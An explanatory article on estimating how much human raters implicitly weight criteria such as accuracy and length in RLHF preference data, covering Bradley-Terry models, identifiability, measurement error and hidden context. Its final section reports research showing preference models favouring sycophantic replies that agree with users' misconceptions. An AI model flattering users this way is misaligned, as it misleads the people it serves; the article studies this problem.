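# Inferring Raters' Implicit Weights on Competing Criteria from Preference Data

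## What a preference label records and what a weight on a criterion is

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human judgement. A rater (a person who scores AI responses or chooses between them) reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then shifts the assistant towards responses of the marked kind. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters usually judge by several criteria, such as accuracy, helpfulness, safety and perhaps concision. When the criteria conflict, the rater has to give up some of one to get more of another, but the label doesn't record this trade-off. Inferring raters' implicit weights means estimating from many such labels how much each criterion counted.

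In an invented example, the prompt asks why people on Earth always see the same side of the Moon. Response A explains that the Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to orbit the Earth, and that the Earth's gravity slowed the Moon's spin until the two periods matched. It ends with one factual error, the claim that the far side never gets any sunlight. The far side has day and night, just as the near side does. Response B is correct but curt. It is sixty words shorter and reads, in full, "It spins once per orbit."

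### How choices become a reward model

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the one the rater preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that made such pairs standard. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses for a model to imitate. The contractors then compared model outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model, a second model that scores responses, to predict which output the contractors would prefer. Finally, the team used the reward model's scores to train the assistant.

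Projects differ more in how they collect preferences than in the basic recipe. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations and choose between two responses at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest response, while workers on a separate task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The team mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where anyone can type a prompt, read two anonymous models' answers side by side and carry on the conversation. Users can react to single messages and can also cast one vote on the whole conversation.

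Some interfaces ask raters how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. Anthropic's early interface offered eight grades of preference and no option for a tie. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that graded judgements are usually reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", so little of this detail reaches the reward model. Meta used the size of the preference when it trained Llama 2 but stopped doing so for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. A rater who finds A slightly better and a rater who finds it far better therefore generally produce the same training example.

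Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen response is only better than the alternative on the screen, and that both may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a rater may reward a false answer for sounding confident.

Suppose a rater picks A, the long answer with the mistake about sunlight. The rater may have noticed the mistake and decided the explanation outweighed it. Or the rater may not have known the claim was false, or may have skimmed both answers and picked the one that seemed to have taken more work. An accidental click would produce the same label. In all these cases, training raises A's score relative to B's.

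The finished reward model doesn't help much with the diagnosis either. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists what its single score combines: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the layout of the interface. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) write in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that a reward model can accurately predict which response a rater will choose without giving any insight into why.

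The implicit tradeoff in a preference label matters because the criteria sometimes conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained mainly on one of their two kinds of data, helpfulness or harmlessness, did much worse than chance on the other, which means it systematically picked the wrong response. Training on a mixture of both fixed this, so somebody has to choose the balance between them, knowingly or not.

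### Instructed priorities, stated priorities and implicit weights

What raters ought to value, what they say they value and what moves their choices are distinct but easy to confuse. The first is the instructed priority, the importance that the rating guidelines assign to a criterion. Guidelines usually state this in words, but *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports a study that used numbers. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk received a "preference vector" of 0.7071 for helpfulness and 0.7071 for verbosity (defined in the instructions as a suitable length), which weights the two equally, and picked the answer that fitted it better. They were paid one cent per comparison and probably did not apply the weights to four decimal places, so even an exact instruction does not settle what a rater does with it.

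A stated priority is how important raters say a criterion is to them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses PRISM, a public dataset of 1,396 people. Before rating any responses, they marked on a scale from 0 to 100 how much various qualities of an AI response mattered to them. Helpfulness averaged 89.6, factuality 88.7, safety 80.5, and the item on values 54.2. The survey had no question about length.

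An attribute's implicit weight is how much a difference in that attribute shifts the rater's choice, estimated from the rater's choices. An attribute is any measurable property of a response, whether or not the guidelines mention it. Some attributes, such as accuracy, are also criteria. Length often isn't a criterion, so it can have a large implicit weight but no instructed or stated priority to compare it with.

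The guidelines, a rater's stated weights and the rater's implicit weights can all differ on the Moon pair. If the guidelines put accuracy above everything and tell raters to disregard length, B should win. If a rater in a survey gives accuracy 90 out of 100 and thoroughness 70, B probably still wins, though less clearly. But suppose this rater picks A and, over several hundred similar pairs, picks the longer answer about half the time when it contains one more error. The rater's implicit weight on length is then far from zero, despite the guidelines.

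The weights a rater reports can differ from those recovered from their choices without any carelessness or bad faith. An error the rater never notices cannot count against a response, so an implicit weight on accuracy depends on both how much the rater cares about errors and how well they can spot them. Chen and colleagues, who draw on the psychological tradition of "policy capturing" (recovering a judge's weights from repeated judgements), give further reasons. The judge may lack insight into their own judgement or judge inconsistently, or the analyst may have measured something other than what the judge meant by a criterion.

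### From one score to a sum of weights

The link from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each response a positive strength *p*, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is A's share of the total:

P(A preferred) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins three times in four. Reward models use an equivalent form. Write each strength as *e* raised to a score *r*, which may be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

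P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ, or sigmoid, turns a difference in scores into a probability: a difference of 0 gives 50%, +2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%. Because the probability depends only on the difference, adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, warns against reading a raw reward score as an absolute measure of value.

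Training consists of adjusting the reward model so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the penalty is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the rater chose A and the model scores A two points above B, the penalty is 0.13; if the model has them the wrong way round by two points, it is 2.13. The same textbook describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and that description opens the way to weights. In a reward model the score comes out of a large neural network. An analyst who wants to know what went into it can replace the network with something legible, a weighted sum of attributes:

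P(A preferred) = σ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ)

Here *n* is the number of attributes. Each *d* is response A's value on one attribute minus response B's, and each *w* is the implicit weight on that attribute. A positive weight means that having more of the attribute makes a response more likely to win. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) fitted this equation to 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. They had GPT-4 judge each pair on 23 features and coded each difference as −1, 0 or +1. Movva and colleagues also include an intercept, a constant inside the brackets that accounts for any general tendency to choose the response labelled A.

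We can compare the Moon pair on two attributes, accuracy and length, where one unit of accuracy is one factual error fewer and one unit of length is thirty extra words. Suppose that a regression on many choices has produced weights of 1.2 on accuracy and 0.6 on length. A is one unit less accurate than B and two units longer, so the weighted sum is 1.2 × (−1) + 0.6 × 2 = −1.2 + 1.2 = 0. The sigmoid of 0 is one half, so A, the fuller answer with the error, wins half the time.

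*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), which applies the same regression to choices made by language models, calls each product of weight and difference a contribution. On the Moon pair, accuracy contributes −1.2 and length +1.2, and neither decides the matter. Changing the pair while keeping the weights shows how the balance tips:

| Response A compared with B | Sum | Chance that A wins |
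|---|---|---|
| One more error, 30 words longer | −0.6 | 35% |
| One more error, 60 words longer | 0 | 50% |
| One more error, 90 words longer | +0.6 | 65% |
| Two more errors, 60 words longer | −1.2 | 23% |
| Equally accurate, 60 words longer | +1.2 | 77% |

The ratio of the two weights, 1.2 / 0.6 = 2, is the rate at which this rater trades accuracy for length. Two extra units of length, or sixty words, offset one additional error. People who ask how a rater balances accuracy against another criterion usually want this ratio. Doubling both weights to 2.4 and 1.2 leaves the ratio unchanged but makes the rater's choices more predictable. The answer that is ninety words longer with one more error would then win 77% of the time instead of 65%. Shrinking both weights by the same factor would make the choices noisier.

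A weighted sum is a strong simplification. It lowers the score as much for a third error as for the first, and it gives thirty extra words the same effect in a one-line answer as in an essay. Even the Bradley-Terry model it builds on is, as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 2*, "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Encouragingly, Sharma and colleagues' 23-feature sum correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, against roughly 72% for a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. But accurate prediction does not show that the individual weights are right, because when two attributes tend to occur together, different ways of dividing the weight between them can predict equally well.

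### Reading a coefficient

A fitted weight is a coefficient in a logistic regression, and its natural unit is awkward. It gives the change in the logarithm of the odds, where odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Raising *e* to the power of the weight makes it more readable. For length, e^0.6 is about 1.8, so thirty more words multiply A's odds by 1.8. For accuracy, e^1.2 is about 3.3, so one error fewer more than triples them. (Movva and colleagues write that this factor multiplies the log-odds. It multiplies the odds.)

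An odds ratio is the same whatever the starting win rate, but very few people think in odds. The effect on win rate is the change, in percentage points, in the chance that a response is chosen when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed. This effect depends on the starting win rate. Thirty more words raise an evenly matched response from 50% to 65%, but they raise one that already wins 77% of the time only to 86%. Researchers therefore average the effect over the pairs in a dataset.

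Published figures need to be compared with care because papers define effects differently. Sharma and colleagues report that the presence of a single feature changes a response's chance of winning by up to about 6 percentage points. For a pair that would otherwise be even, that corresponds to a weight of roughly 0.24, well below those in the Moon example. Movva and colleagues define their effect as the change between pairs where the attribute favours A and pairs where it favours B. Read literally, this definition gives a figure about twice as large for the same weight. The two papers also differ in what they hold constant. Sharma and colleagues fit all 23 features together, whereas Movva and colleagues take one attribute at a time and control only for length.

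The size of a weight depends just as much on the units used. In the Moon example, measuring length in units of sixty words instead of thirty would raise its weight to 1.2, equal to the weight on accuracy, with no change in anybody's behaviour. Movva and colleagues address this by measuring each attribute in standard deviations, relative to how much it typically varies in the dataset. This makes coefficients comparable within one dataset, but a standard deviation of length may be many more words in one dataset than in another.

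Researchers use several kinds of evidence to estimate these weights and test what they mean. The simplest is a regression of choices on attributes picked in advance, such as length or truthfulness. Automatic methods search the responses for attributes that nobody thought to list. In controlled experiments, researchers change one attribute of a response and see whether raters choose differently. Researchers can also compare choices with written principles, which is most informative when one principle favours response A and another favours response B. Changing the rating instructions tests whether the weights follow the instructed priorities. Surveys and written explanations provide raters' own accounts, which researchers can compare with the raters' choices. Repeated ratings and comparisons between raters show whether a weight is particular to one person, shared by a group, or specific to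 the day it was measured.

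## When choices can identify a weight and when they cannot

More labels make a fitted weight more precise, but some weights cannot be determined by any number of labels. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a model of how people choose as identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of choices would reveal a reward function that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Recovering the weight on each attribute requires more than that, because two sets of weights can predict the same choices on every available pair and still imply that the rater cared about different things.

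### Responses have to differ

If paired responses never differ on an attribute, a weight of 50 fits the choices exactly as well as a weight of 0. Suppose all the answers about the Moon come from models that are never rude. A rater who would reject any rude answer never sees one, so the lack of a measured preference for politeness reflects how the models behave and isn't evidence that raters don't care about it. Movva and colleagues call the preferences that raters can reveal in a given dataset its "measurable preferences".

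The same limit applies inside a reward model. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, treat a reward model's last layer as a set of weights on a few thousand internal features. They rewrite the Bradley-Terry objective so that the features appear only as the chosen response's minus the rejected one's, then argue that the learned weights roughly follow the directions in which these differences vary most. The second step deserves caution because it centres the differences at zero, which removes the average lean towards the responses raters chose. The remaining covariances would be identical if every label were reversed. They show how the paired responses vary, but the direction of the raters' preferences has to come from the labels.

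Rare attributes cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose that in 1% of pairs, one response contains a broken table and the other doesn't. A raw weight of −3 means that the response with the broken table loses 95% of the time. But the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the standardised weight is −0.3, which looks minor. It helps to report how many pairs differ on each attribute, and it is better still to draw the two responses from models that behave differently.

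### Correlated and omitted attributes

Choices cannot identify separate weights for attributes that always vary together. If one error fewer always came with exactly thirty more words, weights of 1.2 on accuracy and 0.6 on length would predict the same choices as 1.8 and 0, or 0 and 1.8. The choices would identify only the sum of the two weights. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, borrow the relevant condition, called positivity, from causal inference. It requires every combination of the attributes to have some chance of occurring. They point out that complete answers usually need elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. An analyst depends on those few answers to separate the two qualities.

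Pairs in which the criteria conflict are especially informative. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) considers two equally large groups of users with different reward functions. If the two functions agree on every pair in the data, the choices don't show which group a user belongs to, and the expected error rate is 50%, the same as guessing.

Perfect correlation is unusual. Partial correlation leaves the weights identifiable but makes their estimates less precise. A common check is the variance inflation factor, which measures how much an attribute's correlation with the others increases the variance of its estimated coefficient. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied how citations affect choices between AI-written answers to scientific questions. All of its variance inflation factors were below 2, so the other attributes together explained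 less than half of the variation in any one attribute.

No such check covers an attribute that the analyst never measured. Its influence shows up in the weights of measured attributes that correlate with it. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), which infers policymakers' priorities from whom their policies serve, gives the example of a racially biased policymaker. If the analyst leaves race out of the model, the policy may appear to favor people at an income level that correlates with race. The paper advises treating the choice of variables as a substantive decision. With preference labels, an analyst can add plausible attributes and see whether the weights change, but this only covers attributes someone has thought of.

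### When accuracy is measured badly

Measuring an attribute badly is a way of half omitting it. Suppose that raters' verdicts depend on accuracy alone. To keep the algebra exact, let the outcome be linear, such as a score for how much better A is than B. Write T for the difference in true accuracy and L for the difference in length, both scaled to have a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.6. The outcome is

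Y = 1 × T + 0 × L + noise.

The analyst cannot see T, only M, which equals T plus random error. The error might come from a model judge that misses some factual mistakes when counting them. M's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from T. A reliability of 0.5 means the error has as much variance as T, so the variance of M is 1 + 1 = 2. The error is unrelated to everything else, so M, like T, has a covariance of 1 with Y and 0.6 with L.

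Ordinary least squares picks the weights *a* on M and *b* on L that leave a remainder uncorrelated with both. This gives two equations, one for the covariance of Y with M and one for its covariance with L:

1 = 2a + 0.6b

0.6 = 0.6a + b

The second equation gives b = 0.6 − 0.6a. Substituting this into the first gives 1 = 2a + 0.36 − 0.36a, so 1.64a = 0.64 and a = 0.39. Then b = 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.39 = 0.37. Length gets almost the same weight as measured accuracy, although the raters ignored length.

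The reason is that longer answers tend to be more accurate. Once the measure of accuracy is noisy, length carries some of the information about accuracy that the measure lost, and the regression uses it. The amount depends on the reliability:

| Reliability of measured accuracy | Weight on measured accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
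| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy left out entirely | – | 0.60 |

Rescaling M to a variance of 1 before the analysis raises its weight in the third case from 0.39 to 0.55 but leaves the weight on length at 0.37. A logistic regression on choices would give somewhat different numbers with the same pattern. The variance inflation factor would be only about 1.2, too low to suggest a problem, because measured accuracy and length correlate at only 0.42.

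Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how easily this error can be mistaken for a finding. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Controlling for recorded temperature removed the link. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, left a partial correlation of 0.33. A spurious link appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

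Larger samples make this problem worse, because they let the analyst detect the spurious weight with more confidence. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's settings, with 30,000 observations, correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gave one 76% of the time. Even with a reliability of 0.8, the rate was 25%. Preference datasets often contain tens of thousands of pairs, so a small but "highly significant" weight on length is about what one would expect from an imperfect measure of quality.

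Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build the measurement error into the analysis. In the example, an analyst who knows that M's reliability is 0.5 can remove the error variance from the first equation, which becomes 1 = a + 0.6b. The solution is then a = 1 and b = 0, the correct weights. If the reliability is uncertain, the analyst can try a range of values and see which one brings the weight on length to zero. This correction assumes that the errors are random. If length inflates a model judge's accuracy scores, the errors correlate with length, and the correction doesn't remove them.

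### Weights are relative to noise

A logistic coefficient has no fixed yardstick. One way to arrive at the Bradley-Terry model is to imagine that the rater adds up underlying concerns, v₁d₁ + v₂d₂, that random noise of typical size *s* then disturbs the total, and that the rater picks A if the result is above zero. With noise of the right shape, the chance of picking A is

σ((v₁d₁ + v₂d₂) / s).

The choices identify v₁/s and v₂/s but not v₁, v₂ and *s* separately. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) notes that this also holds for bell-shaped noise, because multiplying all the utilities, noise included, by any positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

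Suppose a careful rater has the weights from the Moon example, 1.2 on accuracy and 0.6 on length, and a hurried rater has the same concerns but twice the noise. The hurried rater's fitted weights are then 0.6 and 0.3. Shown two equally long answers, the careful rater picks the more accurate one 77% of the time and the hurried rater 65%. This difference comes from noise, since both raters care equally about accuracy. The ratio of the accuracy weight to the length weight is 2 for both, so ratios are safer to compare between raters or datasets than the weights themselves, unless the weight in the denominator is close to zero, which makes the ratio erratic.

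The ratio of two coefficients is more reliable than their individual sizes, but it can still be wrong. In simulations by *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026), analysts had to use people's past choices to guess which options they had considered. When the options' attributes stayed fixed from one choice to the next, guessing distorted the size of two coefficients but left their ratio almost exactly right. When the attributes varied, the ratio was wrong too. Preference data resemble the second case because every pair contains new responses, although raters do see both options.

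A more direct threat is noise that affects one attribute more than another. Raters can see length at a glance, but finding factual errors takes effort. If the careful rater notices an error only half the time, the answer with the error wins against an equally long one without it 37% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.55 on accuracy. The weight on length is still 0.6, so the ratio of accuracy to length falls from 2 to 0.9, and the rater seems willing to trade an error for about 28 words instead of 60.

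*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models such lapses. The log-odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus β × Δ, where Δ is the difference in value the rater would see on careful reflection and β measures attention. If choices split evenly, either the responses are about equally good or the difference is large but hard to see. More labels improve the estimate of β × Δ but cannot separate β from Δ. Each label is also less informative when attention is lower, so halving β roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to find out which response is better.

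Xing checks how much β can vary on a task with known right answers. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgements about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the gap was the same for everyone, yet the fitted slopes ran from 0.45 to 2.70, a sixfold range. Response times provided information that the choices didn't, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Judging angles differs greatly from judging essays, so the sixfold range may not carry over to raters of AI responses. Still, recording how long raters take would require little effort, and showing them the same pair twice measures their noise directly.

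### Weighted sums and vetoes

In a weighted sum, enough extra length can make up for any error, but some raters don't accept that trade. For example, a rater might reject any answer with a factual error if the other answer has none, and choose by length in all other cases. A weighted sum may still predict this rater's choices perfectly by putting a very large weight on accuracy. If the rater always follows this rule, the fit keeps improving as that weight grows without limit, so the reported weight depends on when the software stopped.

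Preference data can distinguish a veto from a large weight only if they include pairs on which the two rules disagree. The table compares the veto rater with a rater who gives each error a weight of 4 and every thirty words a weight of 1. When length decides, the veto rater also gives every thirty words a weight of 1.

| Response A compared with B | Chance that A wins: weighted sum | Chance that A wins: veto |
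|---|---|---|
| No errors in either, A 60 words longer | 88% | 88% |
| One error against none, A 60 words longer | 12% | 0% |
| One error against none, A 120 words longer | 50% | 0% |
| One error against none, A 180 words longer | 88% | 0% |
| Two errors against one, A 60 words longer | 12% | 88% |

The second row barely separates the rules, since a slightly larger weight on accuracy would bring the 12% close to zero. The fourth row separates them well, and so does the last, where both answers contain errors and the veto rater goes back to choosing by length. In a regression, the analyst can add a term that equals the length difference when exactly one response contains an error and zero otherwise. The term's coefficient is zero for the weighted sum but negative for the veto rater, whose weight on length it cancels. This test can distinguish the rules only if the data include pairs in which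 the answer with the error is much longer, and researchers may have to write such pairs themselves.

Hou and colleagues ran a test of this kind by adding an interaction between response length and citation diversity to all ten of their final regressions, which covered human raters and four model judges on two datasets. The interaction was significant in only one regression, for a model judge. That is mildly reassuring about this pair of attributes, but they did not test for vetoes on any others.

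The weight on an attribute can also change with the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, whose ideal level is higher for a summary than for creative writing, so making an answer more concise might help in one task and hurt in the other. Squared terms and separate weights for each type of prompt can represent this, but they require more data for every weight.

### Pooled raters and hidden context

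Suppose half the raters have a weight of +1 on an attribute and the other half have a weight of −1. When A has *d* more of the attribute than B, the first half choose A with probability σ(d) and the second half with probability σ(−d). These probabilities add up to 1, so the pooled choices split 50–50 and the pooled weight is zero, just as it would be if none of the raters cared about the attribute.

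When groups are unequal in size, the pooled weight can differ from the mean weight. If 80% of raters have a weight of −0.5 and 20% have a weight of +4, the mean weight is +0.4. But on pairs that differ by one unit, A wins 49.8% of the time, so the pooled weight is about zero. Raising the minority's weight from 4 to 10 raises the mean to +1.6 but barely changes the pooled weight, because those raters already choose A 98% of the time and can't choose it much more often.

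In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the question the rater was answering. They prove that when hidden context is present and every pair of options is equally likely to come up, standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. This happens because fitting a Bradley-Terry model adjusts each response's score until its predicted average win rate matches the observed one. A response that wins more often on average therefore gets a higher score, regardless of who preferred it or how strongly.

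Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of them from well-off families. The majority would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but the information matters a great deal to the minority. To use invented numbers, if 80% of students lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, students gain 1.2 points on average. But answers that include the information lose four comparisons out of five, so training removes it from the chatbot's answers.

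Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context only adds noise that is independent and follows the same distribution for every response. Otherwise, no method can guarantee that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Their method estimates a distribution of scores for each response, which shows where hidden context affects the ratings but doesn't identify that context. In one version trained on Anthropic's data, the responses themselves accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness labels, 77% with the harmlessness labels, and 53% with both sets pooled. The share fell because the pooled data didn't indicate whether raters had been judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

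Pooling and uneven attention can also make choices circular, meaning that no single set of scores can produce the margins between A and B, B and C, and C and A. Xing looked for this in 15,001 votes between 32 models on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models. Circular patterns made up 4.2% of the variation, against 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). The best single score per model therefore cannot be exactly right, though it loses only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. A single score can rank models well and still hide disagreement over individual attributes, because those disagreements partly cancel out over many prompts.

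### Fixed effects and random slopes

An analyst can remove the effect of some hidden context by comparing only responses that share it. In the PRISM data, up to four models answered a participant's opening prompt, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. If a generous scorer often asks for essays, long answers will be associated with high scores even if that scorer has no preference for length. Chen and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the conversation's average from each attribute, so an answer counts as long only relative to the others in its conversation. This is equivalent to a conversation fixed effect, a separate constant for each conversation that absorbs whatever its answers have in common. Much variation remained to be explained, since the scores in a typical conversation spanned 52 points.

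Preference pairs already provide part of this protection, because only the difference between the two scores affects the choice. But a fixed effect can absorb too much. *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals* (2026), which deals with consumer choice, gives every product its own constant, which absorbs the product characteristics that have the same value for every buyer. Giving each AI model a constant would similarly absorb anything the model does in all its responses, and a weight on that behaviour could not be identified, again for lack of variation.

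Fixed effects also don't account for differences in raters' weights. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask specialised questions and like the jargon in the answers they receive. Comparing answers within each conversation correctly shows that these raters prefer jargon, but it doesn't show what a layperson would choose on the same prompt. In a simulation based on Anthropic's data, the researchers tied raters' objectives completely to the kind of prompt the raters wrote. All three reward models they trained were less than 55% accurate on pairs that combined an objective with the other kind of prompt. Accuracy rose as the researchers mixed prompts and objectives more freely.

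Random slopes let the weight on length vary between raters. Each rater's weight is the average plus a personal deviation, and the regression estimates both the average and how widely the deviations spread. For the raters split between +1 and −1, the average would be near 0 and the spread near 1, while for raters who don't care about length, both would be near 0. This method requires a record of who made each choice and a fair number of choices per person. When someone has made only a few, it pulls their estimate towards the average. The PRISM participants held a median of six conversations, and Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people weighted length but could not estimate any one person's weight well.

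The analyst chooses what a slope may vary by. Hou and colleagues began with slopes that varied by question type, by subject and by which two AI models had written the answers, then removed the terms that were not useful enough to keep. None of the slopes varied by rater, so if the 102 researchers whose votes they used had included two groups with opposite preferences about citations, the average weight would have hidden the difference.

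### Good prediction is not evidence of cause

Researchers usually test a fitted model by estimating the weights from some of the choices and checking how well they predict the rest, which are called held-out choices. This detects weights that merely fit chance patterns and shows whether added detail improves prediction. Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a stronger model of the average rater improved it by 1.11.

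But giving a criterion weight can improve prediction even when raters ignored that criterion. In the measurement-error example, measured accuracy alone explains 50% of the variation in true accuracy. Adding length, which the raters ignored, raises this to 61%. An analyst who kept every criterion that improved prediction on held-out choices would keep length every time, because length is correlated with true accuracy in the held-out pairs just as it is in the pairs used for fitting.

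A reward model trained on data where two criteria are correlated can become less accurate when that correlation changes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took responses from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate scores for truthfulness and instruction following, and labelled pairs using a rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction following three quarters. A reward model trained on pairs where the two scores had a correlation of 0.6 was 67.8% accurate on new pairs of the same kind, but only 59.7% accurate on pairs where the correlation was negative. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the criteria in ordinary training data are about as correlated as they were in this experiment's training pairs.

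Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a larger gap in simulated robot tasks. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons whose true basis they knew, and the models predicted 93% to 98% of held-out preferences. Robots trained on the learned rewards did badly. One meant to scratch an itch succeeded 1% of the time, against 97% for a robot trained on the true reward. In nearly all the training examples for the feeding task, the robot had approached the patient's face from the front, so "further towards the head" predicted success as well as "closer to the mouth". The robot trained on the learned reward moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

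Hou and colleagues therefore describe their weights as correlations and don't claim that citations caused anyone's choice. A causal claim about length needs evidence from pairs in which length changes but accuracy doesn't, ideally with raters randomly assigned to versions.

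## Regressing choices on attributes chosen in advance

The most direct way to estimate implicit weights is to decide beforehand which attributes might matter, measure them in every response, and regress the raters' choices on the differences between responses. Researchers have done this for many attributes, such as truthfulness, friendliness, bullet points and citations. The method takes few resources and its output is easy to read, but two teams using nearly the same equation reached opposite conclusions about whether people like citations.

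### From a list of attributes to a set of weights

The analyst first needs a list of attributes. Sharma and colleagues had the language model Claude 2 brainstorm features, then merged those with similar meanings, leaving about two dozen, including "truthful", "relevant", "funny" and "authoritative". Other lists are narrower. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025), for instance, tested "reasoning and nuance" and found that it made a response more likely to receive a user's highest score.

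The next step is to annotate each response. Code can count words and headings almost without error but can't determine whether a claim is true. People can judge accuracy, but slowly and at some expense, so most large studies use a language model. Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two responses was more truthful, more polite and so on, with the option of calling them similar. Covering every feature in every pair took 345,000 judgements. The team checked labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2 as the annotator. That agreement is only partly reassuring, because both models may label confident prose as accurate even when it is wrong.

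The analyst can then turn the annotations into differences within each pair in several ways. Suppose one pair has answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another has answers of 20 and 40. Recording only which answer is longer treats the two pairs alike, and so does subtracting the lengths. Dividing the difference by the total length gives 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second, which is closer to what a reader would notice.

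The next step is to fit the logistic regression. Sharma and colleagues used a Bayesian version, which combines the data with a prior, an assumption about plausible weights made before seeing any choices. Their prior was centred on zero and very narrow, so it pulled every weight towards zero. By a rough calculation, if half the pairs differ on a feature, this prior lowers the feature's weight by about 0.07, a non-trivial amount given that the largest published effect corresponds to a weight of about 0.24.

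Finally, the analyst tests the weights on pairs left out of the fit. Sharma and colleagues measured 71.3% accuracy on 1,000 such pairs, so sampling error alone could move the figure by nearly three points either way. That margin is too wide to tell whether their weighted sum or the large preference model predicted better.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues examined whether preference data favor sycophancy, which they define as seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways. Holding the other features fixed, raters in the helpfulness pairs of Anthropic's public hh-rlhf dataset were more likely to prefer a response that better matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, and also more likely to prefer a more truthful one.

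Two details affect how to interpret the agreement effect. The crowdworkers who chose between the responses had also written the prompts, so a response that agreed with the user agreed with the rater. The effect is also the sum of two weights, one for agreeing with what the user stated and one for agreeing with what the user implied. The estimates of these weights were negatively correlated, which suggests that the data could not separate them well. Reporting the sum was sensible, but it helps agreement rank near the top because every other feature has only one weight.

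To test how much the result depended on their choices, the team refitted the model six times, each time leaving out a different sixth of the data. They also dropped features one at a time to see how the remaining weights changed. Agreement with the user was always among the strongest predictors, although authoritativeness ranked higher in some versions. Dropping known features gives some idea of how much an unmeasured feature could matter, provided it resembles those on the list.

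Users may often be right, in which case a response that agrees with them is also accurate. If GPT-4 measures truthfulness imperfectly, the regression will attribute to agreement some of the weight that raters place on truthfulness. Separating the two requires examples in which the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues built such a test from 266 misconceptions. They took some from an existing set of questions about common falsehoods and some from a podcast on bad health advice, and had GPT-4 generate the rest. In each prompt, the user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The team compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply agreeing with the user. To make the agreeing replies as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a preference model scored highest.

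The preference model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgements, scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The gap between the two kinds of correction suggests that the bare correction scored poorly largely because it lacked an explanation.

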